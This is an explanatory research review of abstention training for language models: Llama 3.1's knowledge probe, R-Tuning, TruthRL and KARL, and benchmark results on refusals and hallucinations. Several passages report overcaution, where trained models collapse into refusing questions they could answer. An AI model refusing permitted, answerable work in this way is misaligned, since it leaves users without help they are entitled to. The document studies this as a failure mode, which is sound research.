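The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write bogus questions by changing a detail in a question so that it still sounded real but had no known answer. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" could become a question about "Edgar Greenwood". GPT-4o also rated the quality of each bogus question from 1 to 5. To write a refusal, it had to imagine a model that did not know the answer and could not look it up. The refusal could include relevant facts that such a model might know.

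A third prompt instructed the grader to compare Phi-4's answer with the answer key and not to solve the question itself, even if the grader disagreed with the key. This precaution is sensible because Lee and colleagues found judges overriding references that contradicted what they had learned.

Bogus questions fill a gap in Meta's method. Meta took its questions from real text, so they would rarely be about a person or event that never existed. Bogus questions did not solve the problem for Phi-4, which still sometimes made up a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but invented name.

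Refusals were a small part of Phi-4's preference data. Examples about unknown facts and safety together made up 3,000 of about 250,000 examples in the first of two DPO rounds, and 43,842 of about 842,000 in the second.

### How a score can fall as behaviour improves

As post-training progressed, Phi-4 left more questions unanswered on OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. This greatly reduced its hallucinations, but its score fell from 3.7 after SFT to 3.0 in the final model. Before any post-training, it had scored higher than Qwen 2.5 14B's 5.4.

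The reason is the F1 score that the benchmark uses. F1 is the harmonic mean (a kind of average that stays close to the lower value) of two shares. One is the share of all questions the model gets right, *C*. The other is the share of attempted questions it gets right, *C*/*A*, where *A* is the share it attempts. This simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{1+A}$$

The first two rows of the table are an example from Abdin and colleagues, and the last two are invented numbers for a stronger model. The last column is the score per 100 questions, with one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer.

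| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, always guesses | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0% | −88 |
| Weak, mostly declines | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7% | 0 |
| Strong, always guesses | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60.0% | 20 |
| Strong, sometimes declines | 50% | 5% | 45% | 64.5% | 45 |

The weak model's F1 falls slightly, although it now gives 3 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 94. If a model that answered every question loses half its correct answers, its F1 must fall, even if it stops making errors. The strong model loses only a sixth of its correct answers, so its F1 rises.

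Abdin and colleagues point out that some of the weak model's 6% would be lucky guesses, which a user could not have relied on. That is a fair defence of the lower score, but some of the lost answers could also be facts the model knew, and F1 cannot distinguish those from lucky guesses.

### Whether refusals carry over to new questions

A developer can write refusals for only a tiny fraction of the questions users will ask, so the model has to learn from examples when to refuse. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how well Llama 3 8B does this by asking it for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth and sorting its errors into two types.

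An associated error comes from a strong but misleading link. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. An unassociated error is closer to a random guess, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about. To tell them apart, the researchers stopped the model from using the person's name when it produced the answer. They counted an error as associated if this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers.

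One copy of the model was then fine-tuned on 1,000 unassociated errors, with refusals as the targets, and another on 1,000 associated errors. Each copy also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which it was supposed to keep giving. The tests used 200 new questions of each type.

The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It refused 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, even though half its training examples were correct answers. The copy trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

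Cheang and colleagues explain this by looking at the model's activations. Activations for unassociated errors form a cluster that the model can learn to recognize, while those for associated errors resemble the activations for correct recall. A classifier trained on the activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.69 on associated errors.

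Meta's rule probably selects both associated and unassociated errors. In associated errors, probability was concentrated on a few answers, so a model that makes one will tend to repeat it, such as by answering 1872 four times. When the year changes each time, the error is more like the unassociated type, where probability was spread over many answers. If the result holds for larger models, training on Meta's refusals should generalize well to questions where Llama 3 is guessing and poorly to its associated errors. Users may also encounter associated errors more often, since these made up 14% of answers about the most popular people and 1% about the least popular.

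Training a model to refuse uncertain questions can also make it refuse questions it could answer. Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that replaces the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know" and keeps the correct answers to the rest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Natural Questions and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It declined 87.8% of them, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Training on correct answers alone lowered accuracy only to 77.6%, so the refusals caused most of the drop. Meta's broader mixture of training data should make such an extreme result less likely.

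### Rewarding the choice to abstain

SFT prescribes the right reply to each question in advance. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try several replies and rewards the better ones. A developer can then give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (declining to answer) and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average, so it beats abstaining when

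$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 9, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. Meta's rule sets no explicit threshold. If the rule required every sampled answer to be wrong before training a refusal, it would do little to train the model to decline questions it gets right only 30% of the time.

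Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a project of Meta and two universities, tested the reward with λ = 1. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the replies about the lighthouse are 1872, 1891, 1869 and "I don't know". Their rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so "I don't know" has an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely. If the replies are 1887, 1887, 1872 and "I don't know", then "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.30 and becomes less likely. Whether training encourages refusal therefore depends on what the model can currently answer.

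The comparison included a version of R-Tuning that is close to Meta's procedure. The researchers sampled 256 answers per question and made "I don't know" the target if all of them were wrong; otherwise, they kept the reference answer. Another version used the model's own reasoning as the target, ending in either a correct answer or "I don't know". The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, answered from memory.

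| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with refusals (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| SFT on own reasoning, with refusals | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, refusals scored as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, refusals scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

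R-Tuning and TruthRL declined nearly the same share of questions, but TruthRL got 31.0% right and R-Tuning 19.9%. TruthRL was much better at choosing which questions to decline. But SFT on reference answers alone had already lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, so part of R-Tuning's drop in accuracy did not come from refusals. Using the model's own reasoning avoided that drop but hardly changed how often Llama declined. This approach worked better for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 48.4%.

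Wei and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches by giving refusals a full point in TruthRL on questions that the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. With retrieved documents in the prompt, the average score, correct minus wrong answers, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the lack of improvement to the fixed labels, which stay the same even when training changes which questions the model can answer.

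Meta's recipe also includes DPO, which did better with new preference pairs. With retrieved documents, a single round of DPO on a fixed dataset scored −10.1, compared with −16.4 before training. Repeating DPO with new pairs raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, so repeated DPO is closer to its recipe, though Meta does not say in its published steps whether it repeated the knowledge probe in each round.

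In TruthRL, the judge mattered as much as the reward. When a simple rule-based check replaced the model judge, the trained model declined about 96% of questions on the main benchmark and got almost none right. If a check rejects correct answers, the model learns to decline instead of answering.

### When the model learns to refuse everything

Even with a good judge, a reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on everything. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's reward and small batches of 64. Early in training, many groups of replies contained wrong answers and refusals but no correct answers, so training usually favored refusals. The model soon refused every question. All the replies in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stopped.

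Gao and colleagues made the reward depend on the whole group of replies. If at least one reply is correct, refusals and wrong answers both score −1. If none is correct, refusals score +1. This is similar to Meta's condition, except that they repeat the test throughout training. They first trained on half the data with a plain reward for correct answers, so that the model would not settle on refusals too early.

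| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions: correct | Wrong | ARC-Challenge: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 81.7% | 18.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 71.9% | 10.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

KARL kept more correct answers than TruthRL's reward but also made more errors, probably in part because a single lucky answer in a group means that refusing scores no better than a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower the model's score.

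The first stage also had to include some reward for refusing. When Gao and colleagues left this reward out, the model stopped refusing entirely and never started again, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes gives. Training on fixed refusal targets could therefore help prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on abstention can help models decline when they should, if developers apply it carefully.

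Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, give a mathematical account of the collapse. Suppose a model answers with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the logistic function and a lower *v* means more refusals. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model's value *v*₀. If *q* is the chance that an answer is correct, the combined push on *v* is

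$$\sigma'(v)\left[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\right]$$

The first part in the brackets is the gain from answering, and the last part pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Both are multiplied by σ′(*v*), the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The penalty that should prevent the collapse therefore weakens when the model rarely answers, which is when the penalty is needed.

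This alone would not make a model refuse questions it can answer, because for those questions the gain is positive. But when all questions share the same parameters and answering everything would lose points on average, pressure to decline the hard questions also lowers *v* for the easy ones. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, refusals spread within ten training steps to questions the model could still solve. The proof covers simplified models and not ordinary transformers, so the experiment is the better evidence that this happens in practice.

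Che and colleagues propose that the model should always give an answer along with a confidence estimate *c* between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for a correct answer, plus a score of

$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is highest when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The developer hides answers below a chosen confidence level only after training, so the model never learns refusal as a separate action. Mielke and colleagues had used a similar division of labour for BlenderBot, with a separate calibrator to estimate the confidence.

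Other recent methods keep refusals in training but vary their reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for models that use search. It lowers the reward for refusing as the model's estimated chance of being right rises, and adds a penalty to prevent collapse. *TIAR* (2026) has the user choose a risk score *t* between 0 and 1, and a refusal earns 2*t* − 1 points. If correct and wrong answers earn +1 and −1, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A user who sets *t* to 0.9 for a medical question and 0.3 for a pub quiz would then get different behaviour from the same model, which a fixed set of refusals cannot provide.

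## What the Llama 3.1 documents disclose about how the data was used

Meta does not say which training stages used the knowledge probe's data, but SFT is almost certainly one of them. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta lists synthetic data for specific capabilities as a main source of SFT data and refers readers to the part of the paper that contains the factuality section. Meta does not say how many examples the probe produced, although it reports more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for coding.

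### Whether Meta repeated the probe in each round

In each of the six rounds of post-training, Meta collected new SFT data and sampled synthetic data from the latest models. Read literally, that description would include the data from the knowledge probe, but in the factuality section Meta doesn't mention rounds or specify which version of Llama 3 answered the questions.

The version of the model that Meta probed matters because a model should refuse only questions it can't answer. Meta was already collecting some post-training data before pretraining ended, and it added more recent web pages in the later stages of pretraining. If Meta probed an unfinished model using a snippet from those pages, the model could fail a question that the finished model can answer.

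Repeating the probe could also leave the training data with too few refusals. If the first round taught Llama 3 to decline half the time when it doesn't know an answer, the chance that ten second-round responses to such a question are all informative and wrong would be at most 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. A rule that required all ten to be informative and wrong would then produce almost no new refusals, and if Meta had dropped the old ones, the model could start guessing again. Meta could have avoided this by keeping the old refusals or by probing a version without refusal training.

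### The place of the data in SFT and DPO

Meta's breakdown of its SFT data has no row for factuality.

| Category | Share of examples | Average length of final response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 317.1 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 301.9 |
| Code | 14.89% | 374.5 |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | 173.4 |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 289.7 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 740.5 |

Meta likely counted the probe's data under a broader category, probably general English, which would explain why it has no row of its own. A small amount of data would not explain this, since long context has a row with only 0.11% of examples. General English examples average 6.3 turns, with about 317 tokens in the final response, whereas a refusal to a single question might take 20 tokens. The probe's data was therefore probably a small part of the category, unless its refusals were long.

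Meta trained its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 SFT steps and trained on some high-quality sources several times. Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts mostly harmed a model once it had trained on them long enough to learn them, so repeating the probe's data could matter. Meta does not say whether it did so.

It is less clear whether the data also entered DPO. Meta says it used its data on steerability (following a developer's instructions about style and format) in both SFT and DPO, and that it added safety examples to its DPO data, but it names neither stage for factuality. The probe could easily have supplied preference pairs, with the refusal as the preferred reply and one of the sampled wrong answers as the rejected one, much as Microsoft did for Phi-4.

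DPO probably affected how Llama 3 handles factual questions even without the probe's data. Human annotators compared pairs of responses from different models, and Meta trained on the pairs in which the annotators found one response clearly better. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, which includes questions about knowledge. For example, one response might confidently give 1872 as the opening year of the invented Orrin Point lighthouse, which opened in 1887, while the other says "I don't know". An annotator who didn't check the year might prefer the wrong answer, and one who did might prefer the refusal. Meta does not report which preference was more common.

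### Cleaning steps that could remove refusals

Meta cleaned and filtered its post-training data in several ways, some of which could have removed or changed the probe's refusals. The effects described here are inferences, because Meta does not discuss them.

In early rounds, Meta found that its data overused apologetic phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", so it balanced the proportion of examples that contained them. This could have removed refusals that begin "I'm sorry, but I don't know" while keeping those that just say "I don't know", and so changed the wording of refusals more than their number.

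The quality filter could have had a larger effect. Meta kept an example if it passed either of two tests:

- The reward model, which Meta had trained on human preferences, placed it in the top quarter of scores.
- Llama 3 gave it full marks. For general English, the marks covered accuracy, instruction following, and tone and presentation.

A refusal contains no false claim about the lighthouse, but it also doesn't give the year the user asked for. Without the snippet and the failed answers, a grader can't tell a justified refusal from an unhelpful one. If Meta put the probe's data through this filter, the filter may have removed many good refusals, unless Meta exempted them or told the grader how to treat them.

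Meta also favoured complex examples. To remove near-duplicates, it grouped similar dialogues, ranked them by quality multiplied by difficulty, and kept an example only if it differed enough from those already kept. Refusals about the opening years of two lighthouses might differ only in a name, so this step could remove one. If Meta also kept correct answers as targets, a correct answer about one lighthouse could displace a refusal about another, and the data would lose the kind of contrast that teaches a model which questions to decline.

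At each stage, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. The averaged model might not have exactly the same knowledge gaps as the one Meta probed, and it could refuse more or less often than the models that went into it. The size of either effect is unknown.

### Refusing or searching

Meta also trained Llama 3 to use Brave Search for recent events and for questions that require finding specific information on the web. The lighthouse question could fall into the second group, in which case the model should refuse only when search is unavailable.

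Llama 3 could tell whether search was available from the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), where developers switch tools on or off. Meta varied these prompts in training to teach the model to use tools only when they were on. If the probe's refusal examples all had tools switched off, the two kinds of training could work well together. Meta doesn't say whether they all did, or whether it tested the model on unknown facts with search switched on.

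To discourage needless searches, Meta added simple questions from existing mathematics and question-answering datasets, with answers that used no tools even though tools were enabled. Meta does not say that it checked whether Llama 3 knew these answers. If some were unfamiliar to the model and taken directly from the datasets, this training taught it to state facts it didn't know, which went against Meta's own principle.

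### Whether the smaller models had their own probes

The factuality section describes the 405B model by default and doesn't mention the 8B and 70B models. *The State of the Art Is Open*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Meta disclosed more about the development of the largest model than about the smaller ones. In its July 2024 announcement, Meta said it had used the 405B model to improve the smaller models' post-training, but did not say whether this included factuality data.

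Sharing the refusals would do little harm, because an 8B model will rarely answer a question correctly when the 405B model consistently gets it wrong. Sharing correct answers would be riskier. Meta's model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* (the page of technical details published with the model) lists scores on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA for all three sizes before post-training.

| Model | Correct | Minimum share of all questions that only the 405B model gets right |
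|---|---|---|
| 8B | 77.6% | 14.2% |
| 70B | 89.8% | 2.0% |
| 405B | 91.8% | |

The last column is the difference between the 405B model's score and the smaller model's. It gives the minimum share of questions that the 405B model got right and the smaller model got wrong, because the smaller model may have got some questions right that the 405B model got wrong. If Meta had trained the 8B model on the 405B model's correct answers to TriviaQA questions, at least 15% of those answers (14.2/91.8) would have been ones the 8B model failed to give in this test. For the 70B model, the minimum is about 2%. A separate probe would therefore matter much more for the 8B model than for the 70B model.

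Meta found that 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70B models to perform comparably on safety, and it used different safety data mixes for different model sizes. It reports nothing similar for factuality.

### No test of the probe's effect

Meta's post-training benchmarks cover general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and reasoning, code, languages, tool use and long context, but none tests for hallucination. The general-knowledge benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice, so a model gains nothing by declining a question. Meta adjusted its data mix in each round to improve performance on a wide range of benchmarks. If those benchmarks also gave no credit for declining, the adjustments may have favoured guessing over refusing, the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe.

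For its human evaluation, Meta used about 7,000 prompts and asked annotators which of two responses they preferred, not whether each was true. Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced the annotators' choices. It also measured false refusals, but only for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. That test would not show whether Llama 3 says "I don't know" too often.

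The factuality section also reports no ablation, an experiment that compares models trained with and without one ingredient. Meta ran ablations elsewhere and found, for example, that a training mix with 0.1% synthetic long-context data gave the best balance between performance on short and long inputs. Outside researchers can measure how often the finished models refuse and make errors, but without an ablation they can't measure how much the probe contributed to those rates.

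### Other documents from Meta

Meta's other documents on the Llama 3 family add almost nothing about factuality training. In April 2024, Meta announced that better post-training had substantially reduced false refusals, which in the model card for that release means refusals of harmless prompts. The card also lists more than 10 million human-annotated examples in the fine-tuning data, but Meta does not describe a method for teaching the model to admit ignorance, so it is unclear whether the April models were trained on any data from the probe. This matters for experiments on Llama 3 8B, such as the one by Cheang and colleagues, because their starting model may have had no such training.

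The July announcement doesn't mention hallucination or the probe. The Llama 3.1 model card reports more than 25 million synthetic fine-tuning examples but doesn't break them down by purpose, and its section on refusals is about safety. Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), the card for a model released that December, repeats the figure and the wording on refusals and reports no hallucination benchmark. The European Open Source AI Index's entry on Llama 3.3 describes the fine-tuning data as "nowhere disclosed or documented". That is a little harsh, because the Llama 3 paper describes its methods in detail, but it is fair about the probe's data, since Meta published no examples.

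Meta's current models belong to a different family, Muse, so the Llama 3 paper is a poor guide to how Meta trains them. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta rebuilt its AI development process from scratch for Muse Spark, including its data curation and reinforcement learning. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has separate evaluation sections on hallucination and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and on honesty.

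### Stated, inferable and undisclosed choices

The table covers the factuality data for Llama 3.1. "Inferable" means that Meta's documents support a conclusion without stating it.

| Design choice | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Stated | Llama 3 writes them from pretraining snippets |
| Choice of snippets and filtering of questions | Undisclosed | |
| Answering without the snippet | Inferable | The test would otherwise measure reading |
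| Judge | Stated | Llama 3, with the snippet as the reference for correctness |
| Judge's version, prompt and accuracy | Undisclosed | |
| Meaning of "informative" | Inferable | The answer makes a definite claim that addresses the question |
| Number of answers and sampling temperature | Undisclosed | |
| Threshold for "consistently" | Undisclosed | The word suggests all or nearly all answers |
| Target after consistently informative, wrong answers | Stated | A refusal written by Llama 3 |
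| Target after consistently correct answers | Inferable | Probably a correct answer |
| Target after mixed or uninformative answers | Undisclosed | |
| Labelled data on sensitive topics | Stated | A limited set, with no topics or size given |
| Use of the probe's data in SFT | Inferable | Meta names synthetic capability data as a main source |
| Use of the probe's data in DPO | Undisclosed | |
| Amount of data from the probe | Undisclosed | |
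| Repetition of the probe in each round | Undisclosed | Meta sampled synthetic data in general from the latest models |
| Separate probes for the 8B and 70B models | Undisclosed | |
| Unknown facts when search is available | Undisclosed | |
| Effect on hallucinations and refusals | Undisclosed | |

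## How often Llama 3.1 models refuse and how often they are wrong

Meta published no test of the knowledge probe's effect, but researchers have since measured how often the finished Llama 3.1 models refuse to answer factual questions and how often they get them wrong. The most complete results come from HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta.

### Short questions from Wikipedia

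The main HalluLens test uses the 5,000 short Wikipedia questions described earlier, divided equally among ten difficulty levels based on the importance of the page, so obscure subjects count as much as famous ones. Bang and colleagues ran the test three times at temperature zero, and a model's results typically varied by about one percentage point or less.

They assume that every model trained on Wikipedia, so they count every refusal as false. Their hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which makes it hard to compare models that attempt very different numbers of questions. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are easier to compare. If *R* is the refusal rate and *H* the hallucination rate, that share is

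$$W = (1-R)\,H$$

For Llama 3.1 405B, this is 0.4323 × 0.2684, or about 11.6%. The last column of the table gives the result for each model.

| Model | False refusal rate | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.09% | 48.37% | 8.73% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.03% | 37.30% | 30.08% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.62% | 11.6% |
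| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.84% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.59% | 43.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68% | 56.24% | 18.96% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.85% | 85.22% | 12.73% | 73.4% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models tested. Claude 3 Sonnet refused equally often but gave twice as many wrong answers, so frequent refusal alone doesn't explain Llama's low rate. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers but got 43% of questions wrong.

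The Llama and Claude models refused more often on obscure subjects. GPT-4o rarely refused at any level and made more errors on obscure subjects. The 405B model's hallucination rate stayed fairly steady across the ten levels, while its share of correct answers rose as the questions got easier. This pattern would be expected from a model that declines more questions as they get harder and mostly answers those it has a fair chance of getting right.

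The label "false refusal" overstates the loss, however, because many of these refusals probably replaced wrong answers about facts the model could not recall.

### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Whether a user is better off with a cautious model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The reinforcement learning rewards described earlier, in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs λ, can put a number on this. If *C* is the percentage of questions a model gets right and *W* the percentage it gets wrong, its score per 100 questions is

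$$C - \lambda W$$

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 4.6 | 0.6 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1 | 21.1 | 12.2 | −23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 | 25.8 | 20.0 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8 | 19.8 | −0.3 | −80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 30.9 | 9.3 | −77.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B beats Llama 3.1 70B when errors cost nothing and loses to it when they cost half a point. The two models score the same at

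$$\lambda = \frac{39.84 - 30.08}{40.15 - 17.89} \approx 0.44$$

Llama 3.3 answers 32 more questions per 100 than Llama 3.1 70B, a net increase of about 10 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The extra answers are useful if errors do little harm, for example because the user will check everything. Someone who plans to print a date without checking it would do better with Llama 3.1 70B.

The 405B model scores higher than GPT-4o when the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) is more than about 0.66 times the credit for a right one. At λ = 3, every model in the table scores below zero, which is what a model that refused every question would score. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right, and even the 405B model's attempts were right only 73% of the time.

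### Long answers

A second HalluLens test asks for at least a paragraph, for example on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. It has 250 prompts from the five easier difficulty levels, because models would decline too many of the harder ones. Precision is the share of claims in an answer that Wikipedia supports. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence.

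| Model | False refusal rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.67% | 45.36% | 63.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.47% | 53.74% | 66.27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.93% | 56.94% | 74.44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67% | 52.42% | 75.46% |
| GPT-4o | 0.13% | 71.03% | 84.89% |

The 405B model loses its lead here. Wikipedia supported 57% of its claims, compared with 71% of GPT-4o's and 65% of those from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. A long answer usually mixes facts the model can recall with others it can't, so refusing the whole request is a crude solution. Training a model to decline short questions may not teach it to leave doubtful claims out of a paragraph. Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite targets that skill.

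Refusing also helped Llama 3.1 70B little on this test. Llama 3.3 70B almost never refused, yet its precision was only 1.3 points lower and its recall was 9 points higher.

The differences between the Llama models almost disappear when the facts are in the prompt. On a summarization test run by the company Vectara, Bang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 3.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and 4.0% for Llama 3.3 70B as of December 2024. GPT-4o's rate was 1.5%.

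### Questions about things that do not exist

The questions in a third test are about things that don't exist, so the only good response is to decline or to say that the thing doesn't seem to exist. Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real names to make 8,000 questions about nonexistent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Language models invented another 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The researchers checked the first group against databases of real names and the second with a web search. The table shows how often each model treated the invented thing as real.

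| Model | Species and medicines | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.78% | 6.58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.73% | 7.32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.48% | 2.28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.86% | 14.77% |
| GPT-4o | 65.89% | 18.74% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.74% | 77.98% |

Llama 3.1 405B did best of the 13 models in both groups. It refused only slightly more of the real Wikipedia questions than the 70B model (57% against 52%), but it accepted far fewer invented species and medicines (11% against 41%). So it seems better at telling real subjects from invented ones, not just more inclined to refuse. The 8B model's good results are less impressive because it also refused 83% of the questions about real subjects.

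The probe would rarely have covered invented names like these. If the probe contributed to the 405B model's results, then training on facts the model could not recall also helped it with things that never existed. Knowing more real names could also have helped.

### Changes between Llama releases

The knowledge probe should produce many refusals and few errors, as seen in Llama 3.1, but without an ablation nobody outside Meta can tell how much of this the probe caused. The closest substitute is a comparison with the 8B model from April 2024. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) tested a model they list as LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, presumably the April release. They were studying diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing one token after another, and included ordinary models for comparison. They followed the HalluLens design but had Google's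 Gemini 2.5 Flash write the questions and grade the answers. Both studies also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much the different questions and judge matter.

| Model | Study | False refusal rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Invented species and medicines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Guo and Tan | 10.88% | 16.80% | 72.3% | 96.30% |
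| Llama 3.1 8B | Bang and colleagues | 83.09% | 8.73% | 8.2% | 19.78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Guo and Tan | 18.80% | 10.62% | 70.6% | 79.55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bang and colleagues | 13.85% | 12.73% | 73.4% | 64.46% |

Qwen's refusal rate differs by 5 points between the studies, and its acceptance of invented names differs by 15. On the same measures, the two Llama models differ by 72 and 77 points, far too much for the different questions and judge to explain. A change in Meta's training between April and July 2024 made the 8B model much more cautious. The later version gave about a ninth as many wrong answers, but about half as many correct ones.

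The probe is a plausible cause, but Meta also dropped proximal policy optimization from its recipe in the same period, and that or any change in the preference data could have affected refusals. It is unclear whether either 8B model was trained on any data from the probe.

The refusal rate fell from 52% for Llama 3.1 70B to 20% for Llama 3.3 70B, while acceptance of invented species and medicines rose from 41% to 67%. Bang and colleagues note the difference but don't explain it. Meta may have used fewer refusals as training targets, or its preference data may have favoured direct answers, but both are guesses. Because two releases of the same size differ so sharply, the Llama 3.1 results are a poor guide to other Llama models.

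### Whether the refusals fall on the right questions

A high refusal rate is useful only if the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The Refusal Index of Pan and colleagues, introduced earlier, measures this by letting a model decline questions and then making it answer them. Suppose the results for 100 questions look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right | Wrong |
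|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 30 | 20 |
| Declined, then answered in the second pass | 10 | 40 |

The model got 60% of the questions it chose to answer right, but only 20% of those it had declined, so its refusals were informative. To turn the four counts into one number, the researchers assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly the model tends to decline it and one for how strongly it tends to get it wrong. Both scores follow a bell curve. The model declines if the first score passes a cutoff and errs if the second passes another. The researchers find the correlation ρ between the scores that best reproduces the four counts, and convert it to the index, ρ_S:

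$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

The invented counts give an index of about 0.59. If the model had also got 60% of the declined questions right, its refusals would have been no better than random and the index would be zero.

As a check, Pan and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question and measured how well the frequency of refusals predicted errors. Across models, this slower measure had an 85% correlation with the index.

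On HalluLens questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an index of 0.52, slightly below Qwen 2.5 72B's 0.54. The researchers also used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that were hard even for leading models. The prompts invited the models to decline, so the table does not show the models' normal refusal rates.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Declined | Correct, of attempts | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
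| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 84% | 21% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5% | 74% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 19% | 43% | 34% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |

Llama 3.1 70B declined about twice as many questions as Mistral Large but had almost the same index. Claude Sonnet 4 declined as many as Llama, and its attempts were right nearly three times as often. Llama therefore stands out more for how readily it refuses than for how well it chooses what to refuse. Its index is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.47.

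This is some evidence against the idea that the knowledge probe made Llama 3.1 unusually good at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the other developers may have used similar methods, and Pan and colleagues did not test the 405B model.

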